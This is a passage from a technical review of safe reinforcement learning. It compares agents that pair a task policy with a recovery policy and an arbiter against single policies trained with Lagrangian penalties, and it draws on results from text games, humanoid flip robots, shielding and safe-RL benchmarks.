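At λ = 0.5, the classifier cut total violations by more than a third, but the agent lost almost half of its points. The agent with the conscience had nearly as few violations and kept 93% of the points. One likely reason is that it could plan around the penalty from the start, like Neufeld's Pac-Man agent, which learned both aims together. At λ = 1, the agent scored about as many points as a random one, as expected from a constraint policy that doesn't pursue the task.

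The classifiers were better than the conscience at enforcing one particular norm. Each shaped agent avoided a single kind of behaviour. At λ = 1, the agent that was steered away from killing did it about half as often as the agent with the conscience. But avoiding one violation can increase another. Agents steered away from killing tended to deceive more, probably because the games often offer deception as the milder alternative. While the agent runs, a small classifier has to score each available action once. The same classifiers also work in new games, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues had to train the agent with the conscience separately for each game.

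*Patronus*, a project by Sagar at Delft University of Technology, applied the constraint during training in five games from another benchmark, Jiminy Cricket. A language model labelled game states in advance according to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The agent then subtracted a penalty from the Q-value of any action that led to a state with a bad label, and added a bonus for a good one. A user can change how much each concern counts. Looking up a stored label takes almost no computation, but the method only works where someone can list and label the relevant states beforehand.

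The agent completed 6.29% of the games on average, compared with 6.55% for an agent trained only on the score. For each 1% of a game completed, its total for bad labels was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the score-only agent. The test favours the agent because the labels that guided it also measured its behaviour. Sagar checked 150 of the labels by hand and found that 19% were entirely wrong. In one game, the labelling model gave credit for "care" whenever the game stopped the player from walking into danger, and the agents accumulated this credit. Without that game, the apparent gain in good behaviour almost disappeared, but the reduction in bad behaviour remained.

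## One constrained policy instead of two

An agent made of two policies and an arbiter is itself a policy, because it turns information into an action. A single network with enough capacity and the same information could in principle behave identically. The case for two policies therefore depends on which design is easier to train, check and change. The usual alternative is to train one policy on reward minus a penalty for violations and use a Lagrangian method to set the penalty.

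### How a Lagrangian method sets the penalty

The policy maximises J − w(C − d), where J is the expected return, C the expected cost, d the budget and w the penalty weight, also called the multiplier. An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy for the current w, and then w changes:

w ← max(0, w + η(C − d)).

The penalty w rises while the policy's cost is over budget and falls while it is under. With a budget of 25 and a step size η of 0.035, a policy with a cost of 45 raises w by 0.7 per update.

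This rule tends to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that w adds up past violations, so it peaks when the cost comes down to the budget. The policy then keeps getting more cautious until the unused budget brings w down again. As a result, the cost oscillates around the budget, and the agent violates the constraint on every upswing. The paper's PID version adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, which dampens the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises both rules and also estimates unknown disturbances to the cost.

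Better estimates of the cost would not remove the difficulty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if the cost is below the budget and the largest allowed value if it is above. The best policy can also change abruptly as the penalty changes. In the worked example on per-episode selection, it changed from B, with violations in 14% of episodes, to A, with 2%, at a penalty of 100. In that example, a Lagrangian method could keep moving the penalty back and forth around 100, and the designer would get whichever policy was current when training stopped.

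*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tested these rules on eight simulated robot tasks, using 2,480 training runs. Each task had two cost limits, with ten seeds for each limit. Under the ordinary rule, the average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 combinations of task and limit, by at most 11%. Under the PID rule, it exceeded the limit in seven, once by a factor of 2.7, but the study tried only one PID configuration, with the rate-of-change term switched off. Neither rule was best throughout, and the better rule for a given task often depended on the cost limit.

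Runs also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On one task with a limit of 25, the PID rule's cost averaged 24.85 with a standard deviation of 8.39, so many runs probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

### What each design offers

A single policy can learn behaviour that neither separate policy contains, such as planning a legal route from the start instead of turning back at the private road in Neufeld's example. It also has no handover that could come too late or repeat indefinitely. Training π_R with the arbiter in place reduces the single policy's advantage, because interventions take time and π_R can learn to avoid them.

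With two policies, the designer can change a risk threshold without retraining either one. The recovery policy also doesn't depend on the task reward. If a delivery company doubles its robot's reward per parcel, a fixed penalty for violating the constraint has only half as much weight relative to that reward when training a single policy, but the recovery policy is unaffected. A Lagrangian method could restore the balance, but only through further training, during which the robot may violate the constraint.

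Another advantage of a separate safety filter is that it can be reused. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a safety filter and fallback controller first used to protect a robot steered by a person. Without any changes, the filter then cut a weak learned policy's violations by 63.6% and rarely interfered with a strong one.

Visible control is a weaker argument for two policies, since a single network can also have an adjustable setting. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty multiplier keeps changing between episodes after training. In most test environments, it peaked within three episodes and then declined slowly. An observer can read the multiplier but can't tell from it which aim determined a particular action.

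The reward policy can also come to depend on the fallback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield prevented all violations by the end of training, but the policy was still unsafe without it. Daneshmand and colleagues avoided much of this dependence by training the reward policy to imitate successful recoveries. With recovery switched off, their agent fell 90 times in tests on the Ant robot, compared with 939 times for an ordinary agent.

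### A humanoid that can flip, abort or fall

The most direct test of the two designs comes from robot acrobatics. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, built a system called VAPS for humanoid robots that perform flips. It has a reward policy and two recovery policies:

- The nominal policy copies a recorded human flip. Its training episodes end as soon as the robot strays from the recording, so it never learns what to do afterwards.
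- The abort policy gives up the flip and tries to land on both feet.
- The protective-fall policy accepts a fall but shields the head and hands and limits the load on the joints.

Both recovery policies train from states that the researchers saved while disturbing the nominal policy in simulation, so they practise in the situations where they will have to take over.

Two predictors estimate whether the nominal policy and the abort policy could each continue for the next second (50 control steps) without any part of the robot except its feet touching the ground. Each predictor reads the last 20 observations. To train them, the researchers started each policy from the kinds of states in which it would be in control and recorded when the robot fell.

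At every step, the nominal policy stays in control if its predicted chance of avoiding a fall is above 0.2. Otherwise, the abort policy takes over if its own predicted chance is above 0.87. If neither is above its threshold, the robot begins a protective fall. For example, if the two predictions are 0.15 and 0.92, the robot aborts the flip, and if the abort prediction later drops to 0.80, it switches to the protective fall. It can't switch back during the same flip, which prevents the loops that some two-policy robots get stuck in.

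The researchers set the 0.2 threshold to keep false alarms at or below 1% in stable flips. In simulation, the nominal predictor detected 91.7% of falls, on average 0.42 seconds before they happened. Versions of an earlier fall predictor detected 79% to 86% of falls, 0.21 to 0.32 seconds before they happened.

Ju and colleagues compared VAPS with a single network trained on the flip reward minus a weighted sum of the protective-fall policy's damage penalties. When trained from scratch, this network either cut the flip short or didn't attempt it, so they started it from the finished nominal policy. They also let its episodes continue after a failed flip so it could learn to fall. They tried eight penalty weights with five seeds each and reported the best. The table gives results for a simulated Unitree G1 robot under random disturbances, as percentages of all attempts.

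| System | Flip completed | Head contact | Hand contact | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy alone | 62.1 | 27.7 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Nominal and abort | 59.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Nominal and protective fall | 59.6 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 40.4 |
| VAPS, all three policies | 59.6 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 26.1 |
| Single network, combined reward | 61.9 | 24.0 | 36.1 | 37.9 |

The single network completed as many flips as the nominal policy and slightly more than VAPS, but it barely protected the robot. Larger penalties made training unstable before they reduced head contact by more than about four percentage points. With a lower alarm threshold, VAPS also matched the nominal policy's success rate, completing about 62% of flips with head contact in 4.6%.

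The table supports the third policy less strongly than it supports switching in general. With only the abort policy as a backup, the robot fell in 7.4% of attempts, compared with 26.1% for the full system. The strict abort threshold explains the difference, because the robot falls on purpose even when it has a predicted 80% chance of staying on its feet. Ignoring the option to change course later, a threshold of 0.87 makes sense only if a failed abort does at least 1/0.13 ≈ 7.7 times as much damage as a controlled fall. That is plausible for the head, where the peak force in falls averaged 1,076 newtons with the abort policy as the only backup and 29 with the full system. But the average peak force on the whole body, excluding the feet, was only slightly lower with the full system, at 2,032 newtons instead of 2,110. A robot without fragile equipment in its head might do better with two policies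 than with three.

A better single network might also be possible. Ju and colleagues gave theirs the damage penalties but not the abort policy's reward for landing upright, because they considered the two aims incompatible. They used fixed penalty weights instead of a Lagrangian method. The network also acted only on its current observation, whereas the VAPS predictors had a history of 20. The result is therefore strong evidence against simply adding a penalty to a finished policy's reward, but weaker evidence against single policies in general.

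VAPS also worked on another robot, the LimX Oli. In simulated side flips, head contact fell from 15.5% to 1.1%, while the success rate fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. In 15 of 18 trials on the physical robot, the policy in control at the end met its own objective. The researchers did not report single-network results for this robot.

The backups also protected the G1 at 16 stages of a new nominal policy's training. Changing the nominal policy requires retraining only the nominal predictor.

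### Copying the switching system into one network

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's actions. If the teacher is an arbitrated system, the student could preserve the combined behaviour without separate policies or a switch between them.

Ju and colleagues gave their students a better teacher than VAPS. After each alarm, the teacher ran every policy forward in simulation and chose one that succeeded. The basic student still let the head hit the ground in 23.1% of attempts. Protective falls made up only 12.7% of its post-alarm training data, so the researchers raised that share to half, which reduced head contact to 17.9%. They then used DAgger, a method that runs the student and adds the teacher's actions in the states it reaches to the training data. This reduced head contact to 10.1%, but hand contact rose to 39.7%, more than with the nominal policy alone, and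 the student completed only 56.3% of flips.

Adding memory didn't solve the problem. A student with a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations, still had 15.4% head contact at best. Ju and colleagues conclude that the students learned how to protect the head but not when to start. One possible reason is that the teacher's action changes abruptly at a switch, while a network trained to imitate actions tends to average across such a boundary. The resulting action may be neither a flip nor a protective fall.

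These failures show that imitating actions was a poor way to learn when to switch. One network could still represent the behaviour, since a designer could package the three policies, the predictors and the rule as one large network. Using a single network would also have saved little computation, because running a policy and both predictors takes 0.29 milliseconds, about 1.5% of the time between control steps.

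### Handing control over gradually

A designer can instead use a second policy only during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests shielding the agent early on and lifting the shield as its own policy becomes safe. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar handover from a working baseline policy to a learner, but to reach a goal reliably rather than to enforce a constraint.

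At each step, the learner acts if its proposed action has a Q-value at least 0.01 above the best value so far in the episode. Otherwise, it acts with probability p·ρᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and the baseline acts the rest of the time. In one task, p starts at 0.8 and ρ at 0.995, so random selection alone gives the learner about 11% of the 1,500 steps. Both rise to 1 during training, after which the baseline never acts.

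Before then, the agent inherits the baseline's ability to reach the goal, provided episodes are long enough. The Q-values have an upper limit, so they can exceed the previous best by 0.01 only a finite number of times. The random rule selects the learner only 0.8/0.005 = 160 times on average, even in an endless episode. The baseline therefore eventually stays in control, and by assumption it can reach the goal from wherever the learner has left the agent.

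This argument sets no limit on the harm the learner can do along the way. The arbiter checks whether an action is expected to bring more reward, not whether it is dangerous. Bolychev and colleagues say their method neither imposes safety constraints nor guarantees that the agent satisfies them.

In their underwater navigation task, the baseline reaches the goal but often passes through a contaminated zone. The learner learns to avoid the zone because the reward penalises entering it, so in this task the baseline contributes only its competence at reaching the goal. After the handover, the learner reached the goal in 99.2% of episodes and went at most 0.01 units into the zone on average, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. An agent trained by the same algorithm without a baseline reached the goal in 76.4% of episodes.

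In another task, a robot had to collect a moving treasure on its way to the goal. The learner collected the treasure in 99.8% of episodes, compared with 17.3% for the baseline. But the baseline always reached the goal, while the learner reached it in only 94.1% of episodes, or 85.1% with a different learning algorithm. If reaching the goal were the safety requirement, as when taking a patient to hospital, handing over to the learner would have made the robot less safe. In the underwater task, removing the baseline earlier made the learner less reliable.

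### How fair are the comparisons?

Two-policy systems often start with information that single-policy methods lack. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that their shielded agent clearly outperformed two single-policy methods, which seemed to learn the constraint but did not earn a high reward on every task. However, the shield had access to the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* lists methods that receive a safe controller separately from those that don't, which makes such advantages easier to see.

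Counting the falls from training a recovery policy can also change how agents rank. Daneshmand and colleagues compared their recovery-based agent with a Lagrangian agent and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep every update of a single policy within the budget. The table shows average falls during training. Each estimate in the third column is an ordinary agent's falls divided by the reduction that the researchers report when they count the falls from training the recovery policy towards a single run.

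| Robot | Recovery-based, task training only | Recovery-based, including recovery training | CPO | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15 | about 180 | 17 | 9 |
| Ant | 866 | about 19,000 | 838 | 3,586 |
| Go1 | 830 | about 6,200 | 37,364 | 12,859 |

On this count, both single policies caused fewer falls than the recovery-based agent on HalfCheetah and Ant, but more on Go1. The recovery-based agent still earned the most reward on all three robots, with 2.3 times as much as CPO on Ant. CPO exceeded its limit on Go1, where it ended with 0.96 falls per episode against a budget of 0.05.

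Whether to count falls during training depends on where the training takes place. VAPS trains in a simulator, where falls do no harm, so only its behaviour after training matters. When a robot learns on real hardware, falls may damage it before its policy becomes safe.

Which agent looks safer can also depend on the metric. *Saute RL* (2022) compares agents while they learned to steer a simulated car. A PID Lagrangian agent had an average cost of 13.7, compared with 19.9 for an unconstrained agent. But the Lagrangian agent's worst episodes had higher costs, with 1% exceeding 83, compared with 68 for the unconstrained agent. A single policy can do well on both measures. The paper's own method, which gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input, had an average cost of 0.2, and at most 1% of its episodes had any cost.

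Tuning can also determine which method does better in a comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily identical settings. It also warns that having fewer violations than an unconstrained agent is unsurprising. A new method should be compared with Lagrangian and CPO agents, a shield, a rule-based safety controller and a cautious policy trained on recorded data. Few studies of two-policy agents include all of these comparisons.

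### Independent benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven single-policy methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. No method was best overall. The Lagrangian agent stayed within the limit in 96% of the 24 settings but had the highest reward among the safe agents in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, was best in eight settings but safe in only 71%. An agent with a fixed penalty was safe in half of them. A version of *Saute RL* was safe in only a quarter, although the method had excellent results in its original paper.

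The benchmark also shows that a ranking can depend on a training setting unrelated to safety, the limit on how much the policy changes per update. On a task where the robot pushes a block, reducing this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. Results from small numbers of runs were also unreliable. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score, and with five seeds about 22%. VAPS was tested with five seeds, and the physical test of Recovery RL had three runs per method.

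Neither Tomilin and colleagues nor Spoor and colleagues included a two-policy system. An older benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), comes closer, with hierarchical methods in which a separate safety layer corrects the task policy's actions. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while the hierarchical ones learned reasonably safe behaviour only on simpler robots and struggled particularly on Ant. But on robot arms, the hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety, while the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task.
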